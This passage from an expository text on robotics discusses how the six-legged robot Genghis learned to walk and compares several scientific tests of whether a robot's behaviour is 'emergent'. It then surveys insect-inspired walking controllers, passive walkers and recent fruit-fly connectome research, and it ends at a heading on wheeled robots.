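The designers gave the program a hint by having it start with nearby legs. This leaves all 8,748 possibilities open and changes only the order in which the program investigates them. The designers suspected that a leg's neighbours matter most to whether it can safely swing, and the finished rule refers to exactly those neighbours. The hint saved a little over eight minutes, making the search nearly six times faster.

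Designers' knowledge can rarely be given a number, and this number applies only to this task. The benefit depends on how poor the other order was, and it would probably grow with more conditions to check. With hundreds of sensor readings instead of six leg states, a learner without a hint might spend nearly all its time on irrelevant ones. A wrong hint could also slow learning by making each behaviour check useless conditions first.

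Maes and Brooks supplied much else by hand that has no such price attached:

- The swings themselves were ready-made. The program learned when to start one and did not have to discover how to lift a leg or move it forward.
- The balance behaviour turned each forward swing into a push by the other legs.
- The six conditions already contained the information that the solution needed. A program that had to work from motor currents or camera images would first have had to discover that "up" and "down" were useful categories.
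- The belly switches and the wheel defined success and failure, and reported both almost immediately. A learner that heard only at the end of a minute how far it had gone would have had a much harder job working out which swing had helped.

The minutes of learning therefore followed the twelve weeks in which people had built a robot with working legs and reflexes. The experiment does show that the builders didn't need to specify the timetable, because a program given the reflexes and two simple signals could learn the gait they had copied from insects.

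### Four legs instead of six

The designers also specified the number of legs. Taylor (1993), a master's student at the University of Edinburgh, tested how much this helped the learner by applying the same algorithm to a four-legged robot in *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*. Taylor built both a physical robot and a simulation but ran out of time to try the algorithm on the physical robot, so all the results come from the simulation.

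The simulated robot never learned to coordinate its legs well enough to stop falling over entirely, though with some variations on the algorithm it fell only occasionally. In some trials, Taylor added random errors to the leg movements to imitate the real machine more closely. These errors made the robot perform worse, sometimes drastically.

The likely explanation is geometric. A slow robot stays upright only while its centre of gravity is above the area enclosed by the feet on the ground. In a tripod gait, a six-legged robot keeps three feet on the ground in a broad triangle, with the middle of its body well inside. It can therefore lift half its legs at once and still have some margin for a badly placed foot.

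If a robot had four legs at the corners of a rectangle and its centre of gravity in the middle, the rule that Genghis learned would allow it to swing two diagonally opposite legs together, since they are not adjacent. The robot would then be standing on two feet and would tip over unless it moved fast enough to catch itself. Lifting a single leg would be hardly safer. The other three feet would form a triangle, but one side of it would be a diagonal of the rectangle, directly below the centre of gravity, so the slightest shift towards the lifted leg would make the robot fall.

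A four-legged robot can walk slowly without falling if, before lifting a leg, it shifts its weight or places its feet so that its centre of gravity is inside the triangle formed by the other three feet. But a list of which legs are up and which are down does not show where the feet are. If Taylor's simulated robot had only that information, its preconditions may not have been able to express the rule it needed.

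The results suggest that six legs gave Genghis a good deal of help. Its real motors and legs were imprecise too, yet it learned to walk within minutes, because a rough rule about neighbouring legs is good enough for a robot with six. The results do not rule out four-legged robots learning to walk, since the variations helped and a simulation can be harsher than the real machine in some respects and kinder in others.

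## How can one tell whether a behaviour is emergent?

So far, a behaviour has counted as emergent if no single part of the controller specifies it, so whether it counts depends on how the builders divided the controller. Researchers have proposed stricter tests, but these give different answers for the same robot. Gershenson (2021) wrote in *Emergence in artificial life* that we still lack an agreed definition of emergence, although people have used similar concepts since antiquity.

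Some of the confusion comes from loose use of the word "emergence". Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, quote the roboticist Arkin, who complained in 1998 that people often invoke emergence "in an almost mystical sense" when they discuss robots built from simple behaviours. Arkin accepted that such robots often surprise their designers, but asked whether the surprise came from a poor analysis of the parts or from something else.

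### Two verdicts on a wall-following robot

Steels (1994), in *The artificial life roots of artificial intelligence*, called a behaviour emergent if describing it takes new categories that a description of the parts does not need. He applied this to a mobile robot with two behaviours, one that avoids obstacles and one that seeks walls. When both run at once, the robot drives along the wall, and describing this takes a new category, a constant distance from the wall. The robot does not sense that it is keeping this distance, and neither behaviour uses the category, so Steels called the wall following emergent.

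Ronald and colleagues disagreed. They had modelled their own test on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, in which a person judges a machine from a conversation with it. Theirs has three conditions:

1. Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in one language, the design language.
2. Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes what the whole system does in another language, the observation language.
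3. Surprise: the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

They agreed with Steels that wall following involves two languages, but refused to call it emergent because anyone who knows the two simple behaviours can easily deduce the result.

The deduction is easy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the avoiding behaviour turns the robot away from the wall at 60/d degrees per second, where d is the distance in centimetres, and the seeking behaviour turns it towards the wall at a constant 3 degrees per second. At 10 centimetres the robot turns away from the wall, because avoidance contributes 6 degrees per second and seeking only 3. At 30 centimetres it turns towards the wall, because avoidance contributes only 2. The two cancel out when 60/d = 3, so the robot weaves along the wall at a distance of about 20 centimetres. Neither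 behaviour contains the number 20, which supports Steels, but a single division produces it, which supports Ronald and colleagues.

Steels's test depends on whether the mechanism uses the observer's category, while the test of Ronald and colleagues depends on how hard it is to get from the mechanism to the behaviour. This difference does not involve a disagreement about how the robot works.

Steels's test is too broad. The philosopher Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, gives the example of a circle. A single point has no shape, so "circle" is a new category, but anyone who knows that all the points are equally far from a centre can infer the shape. Bedau follows tradition in calling such properties "resultant" instead of emergent. Fromm, in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, accepts the broad usage and counts the function of any machine, such as a clock, as an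 "intentional" kind of emergence. If clocks qualify, calling Genghis's walking emergent tells us very little about the robot.

### Descriptions and mechanisms

Steels's test does guard against the common mistake of assuming that a rat or a robot seen following a wall contains a module for following walls. *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a textbook chapter by Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, treats this as part of the frame-of-reference problem, which concerns how the designer, the observer, the robot and its environment are related. An observer's description need not match any mechanism inside the robot, because it covers what the robot and its surroundings do together, and the controller is only one contributor to that.

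The chapter gives the example of a friend who gets up from a cafeteria table to attend a class. An onlooker could describe the friend as going to class, avoiding a chair or moving the left leg forward. Each description is accurate and may be useful, but none of them shows that the friend's brain has a separate module for that action, because the onlooker chose where the action begins and ends.

Herbert Simon made a related point in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) with the example of an ant walking across a beach. The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe, but most of the irregularity comes from the beach, because the ant keeps turning to get round obstacles. Someone who saw only a drawing of the path might credit the ant with an elaborate plan. Someone who saw only Genghis's leg movements as it crossed a pile of books might make the same mistake, when much of the pattern comes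 from the books.

Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* (1984) describes imaginary machines, one of which has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each rear wheel. The more light a sensor receives, the faster it drives the wheel it is wired to. If each sensor is wired to the wheel on its own side, the wheel nearer a lamp turns faster and the vehicle veers away. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. Braitenberg described the first vehicle as a coward and the second as aggressive, though they differ only in how two wires run. An onlooker who could not see the wires would probably assume a much more complicated mechanism.

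Brooks wrote in 1991 that intelligence is "in the eye of the observer". This is a fair warning about words such as "follows" and "attacks", since nothing in Genghis's controller corresponds to them. But the remark is too strong if taken literally, because whether the robot crosses a pile of books does not depend on who is watching.

Designers can also mislead themselves by how they name parts. In Brooks's wiring diagram, the balance machine does not measure whether the robot is balanced, and the prowl machine only blocks messages or lets them through. The builders named these machines after what they wanted each to help achieve. Even a reader with the complete diagram can therefore think that one machine produces a behaviour when it only contributes to it.

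### How long does the surprise last?

An obvious objection to any test based on surprise is that it measures only the observer's ignorance. Someone who has no idea how a robot works will be surprised by nearly everything it does. Ronald and colleagues concede that people are easily surprised.

They reply that the observer must already know the design in full, so surprise that comes from not knowing the wiring does not count. They add that it also matters how long the surprise lasts, or how much effort it takes to connect the design with the behaviour. With the wall-following robot, the surprise disappears after a minute's thought.

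The surprise lasts much longer with Langton's ant, a simple computer program that Ronald and colleagues accept as a case of emergence. The "ant" moves one cell at a time on a grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left; on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant eventually builds what observers call a highway, a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends in one direction for ever. The rules are simpler than those of the wall-following robot, but knowing them does not make the highway any easier to predict.

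Their example of flocking is harder to reconcile with the reply. In 1987 Craig Reynolds published a simulation of birds that follow three rules: avoid crowding your neighbours, match their average heading, and move towards their average position. The flock parts smoothly at an obstacle and rejoins behind it. Ronald and colleagues said that this was a clear case of emergence when it first appeared, but that one could now argue it fails the test, because animators have used the method so widely that it no longer surprises anyone. They concluded that the verdict depends on how sophisticated the observer is.

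This concession weakens their position. Reynolds's rules did not change, and working out from them where a particular bird would be a minute later became no easier. People had just got used to the result. Surprise can end because someone has explained a behaviour or because everyone has seen it before, but only an explanation connects the design language with the observation language. The test would be more convincing if the observer had to be able to derive the behaviour, not just expect it.

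One can also respond to the objection by accepting that emergence depends on the observer and specifying what the observer knows. Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, point out that the same phenomenon can be emergent to one observer and reducible to another, depending on what each already knows. They try to make this precise by treating observation as an interaction between two systems that disturb each other.

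In 1992, Peter Cariani defined a behaviour as emergent if it departs from the observer's model of the system. Soler-Adillon explains in the journal *Game Studies* that the observer must set out the states the system can be in, and how it can move between them, before later observations can count for or against emergence. Ronald and colleagues conclude that a researcher who adopts this view should write down what they expect before running the experiment.

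Cariani's approach lets other people check a claim of emergence, since the model is on record. But with a bad model, behaviour qualifies as emergent too easily. If an observer forgets that floors can be slippery, every skid counts as emergent until the observer corrects the model.

In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, Ronald and Sipper later made surprise more useful by distinguishing between kinds of it. They use "unsurprise" for conventional engineering, in which the engineer can predict from a good theory what the product will do. At the other extreme is "surprising surprise", which takes the engineer completely aback. In between is "unsurprising surprise", in which the engineer expects the system to work, and it does, but the engineer cannot fully explain why. They compare this to planning your own surprise party.

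Ronald and Sipper illustrate this with an imaginary face scanner based on a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. The scanner recognises 98.5 per cent of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3 per cent on its first day at the entrance to a city hall. The engineer finds that the lighting is different, but cannot explain the failure in terms of the network's connections and can only retrain it on site. They therefore suggest treating the emergence label as a sign that a product needs especially strict testing. They also expect engineers to drop the label as they understand a method better.

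Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, extended the idea to robots, including those with evolved controllers. They list wall following among the abilities of evolved robots, whose behaviour they call emergent. Wall following can therefore count as emergent when a program evolves it but not when a person produces it by combining two known behaviours. This is consistent with their test, which concerns how a design leads to behaviour. It also means that calling wall following emergent is incomplete without saying how the robot came to do it.

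### Behaviour that has to be simulated

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) proposed a test that does not depend on the observer. Under this test, a large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step until the feature appears or fails to appear. For many systems there is a shorter way. Without air resistance, for example, a formula gives the landing point of a thrown ball without working out its position at each moment in between.

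Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each living or dead. A living cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A vertical row of three living cells turns into a horizontal row and then back again. It is vertical after any even number of steps, so one can tell how it will look after a million steps without simulating them.

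The R pentomino is a pattern of only five living cells in the Game of Life. It grows irregularly and throws off gliders, which are small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid, then stops growing after 1,103 steps. When Bedau was writing, the only known way to find out that its growth stops was to run the game, so Bedau counts this as weakly emergent.

The test is not meant to depend on human limitations. Bedau argues that even a calculator that never made a mistake and worked many orders of magnitude faster than any person would still have to go through every step. If someone as gifted as Newton discovered a short cut to a feature, people would stop calling that feature weakly emergent, but it would never have been so. Bedau leaves surprise out of the classification because it is subjective, so the movements of Reynolds's flock can be weakly emergent however familiar they become,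 provided that no short cut exists.

This test is objective but hard to apply. To be certain that a behaviour is weakly emergent, someone would have to show that no short cut exists, which is much harder than failing to find one. Mathematicians have proved that no single method can determine, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether it will eventually settle down. Nobody has a comparable proof for a robot walking over a pile of books.

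Nolfi, who works on evolved robots, argues that an outside observer can hardly predict a robot's behaviour even with complete knowledge of the interacting elements and the rules that govern them. If so, many robots probably come close to passing Bedau's test. But behaviour that is hard to predict may still be predictable by a short cut, without simulation. Bedau allows for degrees of weak emergence, including a weaker form in which a short cut exists in principle but people have to simulate in practice. In robots, we usually have evidence only for this weaker form.

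Philosophers also discuss strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that no account of its parts could explain. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in current science. There is no reason to invoke it for Genghis either, since the robot's machines, motors, body and surroundings seem enough to explain everything it does.

### Three behaviours of the 1989 robot

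Brooks did not apply any of these tests to Genghis, but he described the network in enough detail for others to try them. The entries below for Cariani's test are partly guesswork, because Brooks did not publish what he expected each network to do before he switched it on.

| Test | Forward motion | Tripod gait | Following a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single part specifies it (working definition) | Emergent | Not emergent | Emergent, but only with the controller divided as it is |
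| Needs categories the parts do not use (Steels) | Emergent | Not emergent | Depends on the wording |
| Departs from the observer's model (Cariani) | For some biologists, but probably not for the builders | Not emergent | Probably not for the builders |
| Lasting surprise (Ronald and colleagues) | Probably not emergent | Not emergent | Probably not emergent |
| Derivable only by simulation (Bedau) | Not on an ideal flat floor, probably on rough ground | Not emergent | Not the general tendency, but probably the exact path |

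The tests agree only about the tripod gait. The walk machine triggers the legs in threes, so one of the parts already contains the category "these three legs together". Anyone who reads that machine knows the gait before the robot takes a step. The gait is at most what Bedau calls nominally emergent, which requires only that the whole have a kind of property that its parts cannot have. This condition is easy to meet, since a single leg cannot have a tripod gait, just as a single point cannot be a circle.

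It is less clear whether the same gait was emergent when Genghis later learned it. The learned rule applied only to neighbouring legs, not sets of three, so the gait would probably count as emergent under Steels's test. Ronald and colleagues might still object that an observer can soon work out which sets of three legs the rule allows to swing. The two gaits could be classified differently even if they looked identical.

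Forward motion easily passes Steels's test, because an observer describes how far and how fast the body travels, whereas the machines for simple walking use only leg angles, timings and triggers. It does less well on Ronald and colleagues' test of surprise, because a reader who has worked through the arithmetic of the balance rule will find little surprising in it.

The builders wired the legs to push the body forward, so its forward motion can hardly have departed from their model. It would have departed from the model of the biologists whom Brooks wanted to refute, such as the insect researcher Bässler. By Cariani's test, the same steps can therefore be emergent for one observer and not for the other. People who claim that a robot's walking "is emergent" usually don't specify whose model it departs from.

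By Bedau's test, crossing rough ground is the best candidate for weak emergence in Genghis. On an ideal flat floor, a formula gives the robot's progress per cycle without a step-by-step simulation. On a pile of books, each contact changes the load on a leg and so how far the leg yields, which tilts the body and changes where the next foot lands. Probably nobody could work out the result without following these changes one by one. Brooks knew from trials that the robot could cross an obstacle, but Bedau does not accept a generalisation from past trials as a derivation.

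Whether following a person counts as emergent under Steels's test depends on how the observer describes it. "Genghis follows a person" uses a category that appears nowhere in the controller, while "Genghis turns towards the side with more infrared activity" describes much the same event in terms found in the steer machine. This is a serious weakness because the test is supposed to be about the robot.

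Following a person is similar enough to wall following that Ronald and colleagues should treat the two alike. An observer who knows what the prowl and steer machines do can easily deduce that the robot will turn towards a person walking by.

The robot's exact path, however, is probably weakly emergent. A short cut from the person's path to the robot's seems unlikely to exist, because each detection lets the robot walk for only a short while, and each turn changes what its sensors pick up next. Uncertainty about whether the person will turn left or right does not make the robot's behaviour weakly emergent, since Bedau's definition takes all external conditions as given, including everything the person does.

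Two other schemes do not settle these disagreements. Fromm classifies emergence partly by feedback and partly by predictability. Genghis's simple walking looks like Fromm's lowest, intentional type, because its designers planned it and can predict it. But that type has no feedback, whereas the balance machine adds up the angles of all six legs and corrects each leg. This influence of the whole on its parts arguably belongs to Fromm's next type, weak emergence.

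Being able to control a behaviour without dealing with the parts that produce it is poor evidence that the behaviour was not designed. Boschetti and Gray, in *A Turing test for emergence*, rank emergent features by whether someone can control them in this way. You can ask a friend to play some music without knowing anything about the friend's cells, but you can redirect a glider in the Game of Life only by interfering with the game's cells or their rules. By this standard, Genghis's ability to follow people should rank high, since a person can lead the robot across a room without changing any of its registers. But a child can also steer a radio-controlled car without knowing how its motor works, and in both machines the designers provided the means of control.

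Bedau's question is probably the most useful one for someone building a robot, because the answer affects how to test the machine. Genghis's builders could check the timing of its tripod gait on paper, but they had to run the robot over an obstacle to find out how much its body would rock.

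## What can coordinate the legs if no part of the controller sets the gait?

Insects walk with many gaits, but a few rules of timing describe most of them. Ferrell's *A Comparison of Three Insect Inspired Locomotion Controllers* summarises the rules that D. M. Wilson set out for cockroaches in 1966. The legs on each side of the body step in order from back to front, and no leg lifts until the one behind it is supporting the body. The left and right legs of a pair alternate. Swinging a leg forward takes the same time at every speed, so an insect that speeds up shortens only the time its feet spend on the ground.

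Under these rules, the length of the cycle determines the gait. For example, in one of the controllers Ferrell wrote for the robot Hannibal, a clock ticks every 0.6 seconds, a swing takes two ticks, and each leg lifts two ticks after the leg behind it. Left and right legs are always half a cycle apart.

| Gait | Ticks per cycle | Lag between neighbours on one side | Legs in the air at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
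| Slow wave | 12 | One-sixth of a cycle | 1 |
| Ripple | 6 | One-third of a cycle | 2 |
| Tripod | 4 | Half a cycle | 3 |

In the four-tick cycle, the front leg lifts four ticks, or one whole cycle, after the rear leg, so the two lift together, along with the middle leg on the other side. A controller therefore needs an adjustable pace and a way to keep the legs correctly timed relative to each other, rather than a list of gaits. In Genghis, the walk machine provided both by triggering the legs on a schedule, but a robot can also walk without such a schedule.

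### A network copied from the cockroach

The computer scientist Randall Beer and the biologist Hillel Chiel, both at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, based a walking controller largely on studies of the cockroach's nervous system. *Heterogeneous Neural Networks for Adaptive Behavior in Dynamic Environments*, which they wrote with Sterling, describes its first test, on a simulated insect. The three agreed with Brooks's general approach but called his controller only "semi-distributed" because it had a central sequencer.

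Each leg has its own small circuit of artificial neurons. One of them, the pacemaker, produces regular bursts of activity on its own and sets the leg's rhythm. Each burst lifts the foot and swings the leg forward. Between bursts, the foot stays on the ground and the leg pushes back. Two sensors adjust the timing. One excites the pacemaker when the leg is as far back as it goes, which helps start a swing. The other inhibits the pacemaker when the leg is fully forward, which helps end the swing.

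Two features of the design coordinate the six rhythms. The pacemakers of neighbouring legs inhibit each other, so these legs tend not to swing at the same time. The rear legs also move through a slightly wider angle than the others, which slows their rhythm. Because of the inhibition, the slower rear pacemakers bring the middle and front ones into the same rhythm, and each leg then swings just after the one behind it.

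One command neuron excites all six circuits. The more active it is, the harder the legs push and the shorter the pause between bursts. As the team raised the neuron's activity, the steps on each side overlapped more, and the simulated insect's gait changed continuously from a slow wave to the tripod. No part of the network specifies which legs swing together, so these gaits are emergent by the working definition.

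A single command neuron sets the pace for all six legs, which resembles central control. In *A Biological Perspective on Autonomous Agent Design*, Beer, Chiel and Sterling tested how much the legs' coordination depended on it. When they cut its connections to the six pacemakers while the insect was walking, nothing changed. When they cut the same connections before the insect had settled into a gait, it needed well over a dozen steps to coordinate its legs instead of the usual one, but then walked normally. Even without the command neuron, the insect could produce all its gaits as long as an outside force pushed it along. The angle sensors were enough to coordinate the legs, though more slowly.

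The sensors mattered most at low speed. Disconnecting the rear legs' backward sensors from their pacemakers eliminated the back-to-front wave in slow gaits but hardly affected the tripod gait. Fast gaits depended more on the inhibition between pacemakers.

These results came from a flat simulation, where the insect "fell" if its centre of mass stayed outside the polygon of its supporting feet for more than 40 milliseconds. Chiel, Beer and colleagues (1992), in *Robustness of a distributed neural network controller for locomotion*, gave the network a harder test by running it on a real six-legged robot and disabling parts of it. The robot could still walk after losing any single sensor, effector or central component, and it could establish stable gaits with either the sensors or the central connections. Damage to the body was more of a problem, at least in simulation, where amputating legs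 gave mixed results.

The team decided that the steps should run from back to front, but they did not choose a particular gait. The gait otherwise depended on where the legs started, so they gave the rear legs a wider angle to impose a reliable order. They also added a reflex because the first version walked jerkily. Much of the rest, including the pacemaker and the inhibition between neighbours, came from Keir Pearson's work on cockroaches.

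### Cruse's rules for neighbouring legs

The German biologist Holk Cruse studied stick insects and described their coordination without pacemakers. In Cruse's model, a leg swings until it reaches a fixed point at the front, then pushes back until it reaches a lift-off point at the rear. Each leg influences its neighbours by shifting their lift-off points. Cruse found six such influences, and Ferrell describes the three main ones:

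1. While a leg swings, it shifts the lift-off point of the leg in front of it backward, so that leg supports the body for longer.
2. When a leg lands and starts to push, it shifts the lift-off point of the leg in front forward, so that leg lifts sooner. The opposite leg receives the same influence.
3. As a leg on the ground moves back, it shifts the lift-off point of the leg behind it farther and farther forward. That leg then tends to finish its swing before the first one has to lift. This influence also reaches the opposite leg.

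A leg's lift-off point is its default position plus the sum of the influences it receives. Suppose a middle leg's default lift-off point is 0 and the leg lands 4 centimetres forward of it. While the rear leg swings, the first rule contributes −1, so the middle leg would lift at −1. The rear leg lands when the middle leg has moved back to 0.5. The first rule then stops contributing and the second contributes, say, +1.5, which moves the lift-off point to 1.5. The middle leg is already behind that point, so it lifts at once. This starts a back-to-front wave, although each rule links only two legs.

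Beer's group also tested these three rules on their robot, removing them in various combinations. Ferrell reports that the group found the second rule promoted the back-to-front wave and the third made opposite legs alternate. On its own, the third rule was the most effective and the second was the least.

Cruse later implemented the model in a simulated neural network, which quickly regained a stable gait after a leg was disturbed. Other researchers got similar results with a large six-legged robot.

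The people who built these controllers copied the coordination of six legs from the animal, where natural selection had produced it, so they did not have to work it out themselves. *Insect and Crustacean Robot Lit Review*, from the WVU NeuroMINT robotics laboratory in West Virginia, points out that Cruse's rules describe behaviour and do not explicitly include the rhythm-generating circuits that may underlie it. An engineer therefore still has to choose a mechanism that follows the rules, and decide which of the six influences to keep and how strong to make them. Cruse could set the strengths from experiments on stick insects, while other builders found them by trial and error or with an optimisation program.

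### Three controllers on one robot

Ferrell tested three controllers on the same robot, Genghis's successor Hannibal, which weighs 2.8 kilograms and has three motors per leg and more than 60 sensors. The three controllers differed in how much they depended on feedback:

- The reflex controller used Cruse's three rules, so the measured positions of the legs determined both the movement of each leg and the order of the steps.
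- The hybrid controller used ready-made leg movements. A leg lifted when it had received a "go" signal from a neighbour and was no longer receiving any "wait" signals.
- The pattern controller, adapted from Pearson's cockroach model, gave each leg a clock and kept the clocks at fixed offsets.

Ferrell rated them for stability, variety of gaits, and efficiency, meaning whether all the supporting legs pushed together. The ratings below follow that order.

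| Test | Reflex | Hybrid | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body on a stand, legs in the air | Good, good, good | Good, fair, good | Good, fair, good |
| Flat floor | Fair, good, fair | Good, fair, fair | Good, fair, good |
| One leg disabled (stability only) | Not tested | Good | Good |
| Legs delayed or obstructed | Poor stability | Poor stability | Good, fair, good |

The reflex controller worked well until Hannibal had to carry its own weight. On the floor, the legs fell out of step about twice in every eight-foot (2.4-metre) run. Hannibal's motors could not keep the legs moving back at equal speeds under load, so some legs reached their lift-off points at the wrong time.

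With the hybrid controller, a leg that arrived early had to wait for its signal, and the other legs dragged it along as "dead weight". If someone held one leg too long, the leg in front of it never received its signal, and the legs stopped one after another until the robot stood still. It would not start again until someone reset the controller.

The pattern controller avoided both problems because it did not use leg positions to time the steps. It moved every supporting leg back by an equal fraction of its stride at each clock tick. Ferrell also made the clocks of the supporting legs pause while another leg climbed over an obstacle.

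The most reliable controller was therefore the one with the most specified in advance. Its leg clocks all follow a common clock, and when the speed changes, one leg's coupling process resets the others to the correct offsets. The gait is closer to a preset schedule that all six legs follow in sync than to one that arises from the legs' reactions to each other.

Ferrell's comparison does not show that timetables are better in general. Ferrell blamed much of the reflex controller's failure on Hannibal's legs, which were very slow at stepping over things, and noted that a robot with much faster legs had crossed small obstacles using rules like Cruse's. A rule copied from an insect may work only with legs that can do what an insect's legs do. The tests were also slightly unequal, because Ferrell disturbed the reflex controller's legs while the robot was on its stand but tested the hybrid on the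 ground, and only the pattern controller had the mechanism for pausing its clocks. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, without statistics.

### Coordination through the body and the ground

The legs of a walking machine also affect each other mechanically, because when one leg pushes, the load on the others changes. This was a nuisance on Hannibal, because its legs moved in tight arcs and strained against each other through the body and the floor. In other machines, the same kind of coupling produces the gait.

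The extreme case is a machine with no controller. Tad McGeer's *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990) described two-legged walkers that go down a gentle slope without motors driving the legs. The body pivots over the leg on the ground while the other leg swings forward like a pendulum. When the swinging foot lands, it takes the weight and frees the other leg to swing. Each landing loses some energy, and the descent supplies just enough to replace it.

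Such a gait is stable if a small error in one step leads to a smaller error in the next. If each step halved the error, about 3 per cent of it would remain after five steps. No part of the machine measures or corrects anything. The designer's knowledge goes into choosing the length of the legs, the distribution of their weight and the curve of the feet, and a poor choice can leave the machine with no stable gait.

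Passive walkers can only walk downhill. In *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers*, Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) replaced the slope with small power sources in three robots. The Cornell University robot sensed only whether its feet were touching the ground, and its controller switched motors on or off once per step. Per unit of weight and distance, it used about as much energy as a person walking, and roughly a sixteenth of what the paper estimated for Honda's humanoid robot Asimo. However, Asimo could do far more, and the Cornell robot used less energy partly because its body was built for one kind of walking.

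Alternating two legs is also much easier than ordering four or six. Dai Owaki, Akio Ishiguro and colleagues (2013) took on four legs in *Simple robot suggests physical interlimb communication is essential for quadruped walking*. Each leg of their robot has its own oscillator, and no signals pass between the oscillators. A leg's phase, φ, runs from 0 to 360 degrees in each step. The leg swings during the first half and supports the body during the second. The phase advances at the rate

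ω − σN cos φ

where ω is the basic pace, N is the load on that leg's foot, and σ is the strength of the response to load.

When σN is half of ω, the leg's phase advances at about 1.35 times the basic pace at 225 degrees, a quarter of the way through its time on the ground, and at only 0.65 times that pace at 315 degrees, three-quarters of the way through. A loaded leg therefore moves quickly into the middle of its support phase and is slow to leave it. If the load is heavy enough to make σN twice ω, the phase stops at 300 degrees, and the leg keeps supporting the body until another leg takes some of the weight.

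The gait depended on the robot's speed and on how its weight was distributed. Owaki and Ishiguro (2017) later built a quadruped that changed from walking to trotting to galloping when they altered only its speed parameter. They still designed the swing, the load rule and the body, but they did not program the order in which the legs moved.

The formula also shows that this robot needs the ground to coordinate its legs. If someone lifted it off the ground, every N would be zero, all four phases would advance at the same pace, and the legs would keep whatever phase differences they had. Hannibal's controllers, by contrast, all coordinated its legs well in the air.

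### Brooks's claim and the insects themselves

Beer and Chiel's robot is better evidence than Genghis that legs can settle into a stable order without a central sequencer. But Brooks was addressing a hypothesis about insects, and how insects coordinate their legs is a separate question.

Recent work on fruit flies comes much closer to an answer. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025), Pugliese, Chou and colleagues simulated the front-leg circuits in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They took the connections among 4,604 neurons from a wiring map of a real fly. They did not know the neurons' other properties, so they drew values for these at random from plausible ranges and ran the simulation many times.

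Steady input from one type of neuron that descends from the brain made the simulated leg motor neurons fire rhythmically, although no neuron in the model was a pacemaker. The team then removed neurons one at a time for as long as the rhythm continued. In 62 per cent of these trials, the same three neurons remained. The first excites the second, which excites the third. After a short delay, the third inhibits the other two. When that inhibition wears off, the cycle starts again.

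In the simulation, stronger input made the rhythm faster. The researchers checked this in headless flies by activating the descending neurons with light, and brighter light made the flies step more often. Beer and Chiel's command neuron therefore has a fairly close counterpart in a real insect. But the simulation did not coordinate the legs with each other, and the rhythms of the left and right front legs had no consistent relation.

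*Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila*, a 2026 preprint, presents evidence that in fruit flies each leg has its own rhythm circuit, that connections within the nervous system couple the legs, and that feedback from the legs and commands from the brain adjust the coupling. According to *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, headless flies in the experiments made walking movements on a slippery surface, while hanging in the air, and after losing the lower parts of their legs.

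The researchers also traced neurons that cross the body and inhibit the circuit on the opposite side, which could explain why left and right legs alternate. Beer and Chiel had built the same kind of inhibition into their network more than thirty years earlier. They also found that slow gaits depend more on sensors, and the flies similarly needed feedback from their legs to slow down.

That network's angle sensors imitated hair plates, patches of sensory hairs on a cockroach's legs. Pratt, Dallmann and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive limit detectors contribute to sensorimotor control of the Drosophila leg*, found that one of the fly's hair plates detects when a leg nears its forward limit. This hair plate's neurons connect to circuits that promote backward movement and inhibit forward movement. The forward sensor in the artificial network has a similar effect.

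Maps of the whole nervous system mostly support Brooks's preference for local control. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) estimated that the strongest influences on motor neurons generally come from sensors in the same part of the body. They compared the overall layout to Brooks's subsumption architecture, with brain regions for learning and navigation supervising lower circuits that can work without them. *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* (2026) reports a separate cluster of neurons for each of the six legs, but also a cluster of about 1,800 neurons that is the main outside source of input to most of the other clusters, so the legs are far from independent. Both studies infer function from wiring, which does not show when a neuron is active or what it does during a step.

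Models that make a simulated fly walk are limited evidence of how a real fly coordinates its legs. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* describes a network with the wiring of a fly's brain that reproduces straight walking and turning. But that wiring covers only the brain, and headless flies can walk with the nerve cord alone. Other modellers have trained a simulated fly body to walk using the wiring of a worm, so success after training does not show that the fly's own circuits work the same way. *Sensorimotor delays constrain robust locomotion in a 3D kinematic model* describes another model of fly walking, in which the only link between the legs is a phase coordinator supplied by the designers.

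Brooks was probably right that insects do not need one part that sequences all their legs. His suggestion that simple reflexes are enough is less well supported, at least for flies, which can keep stepping with little normal feedback from their legs. Biologists call the circuits responsible "central pattern generators", but "central" here means inside the nervous system, and each leg can have its own. The fly seems to generate a separate rhythm for each leg and get the order from the connections between them, almost the reverse of Genghis, which had a central schedule and local reflexes. Stick insects may be closer to Brooks's view. In *A Biologically Inspired Controller for Hexapod Walking*, Schmitz, Dean and colleagues (2001) attributed the insects' adaptability mainly to an "extremely decentralized organization" of leg control.

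## How far did layered behaviours scale beyond walking?

Walking needs little memory or foresight, so Genghis is weak evidence that layered behaviours can also make a robot fetch objects or find its way around a building. Brooks's group tried both, and the best evidence comes from three wheeled robots, Allen, Herbert and Toto.

### Allen and the toy cars

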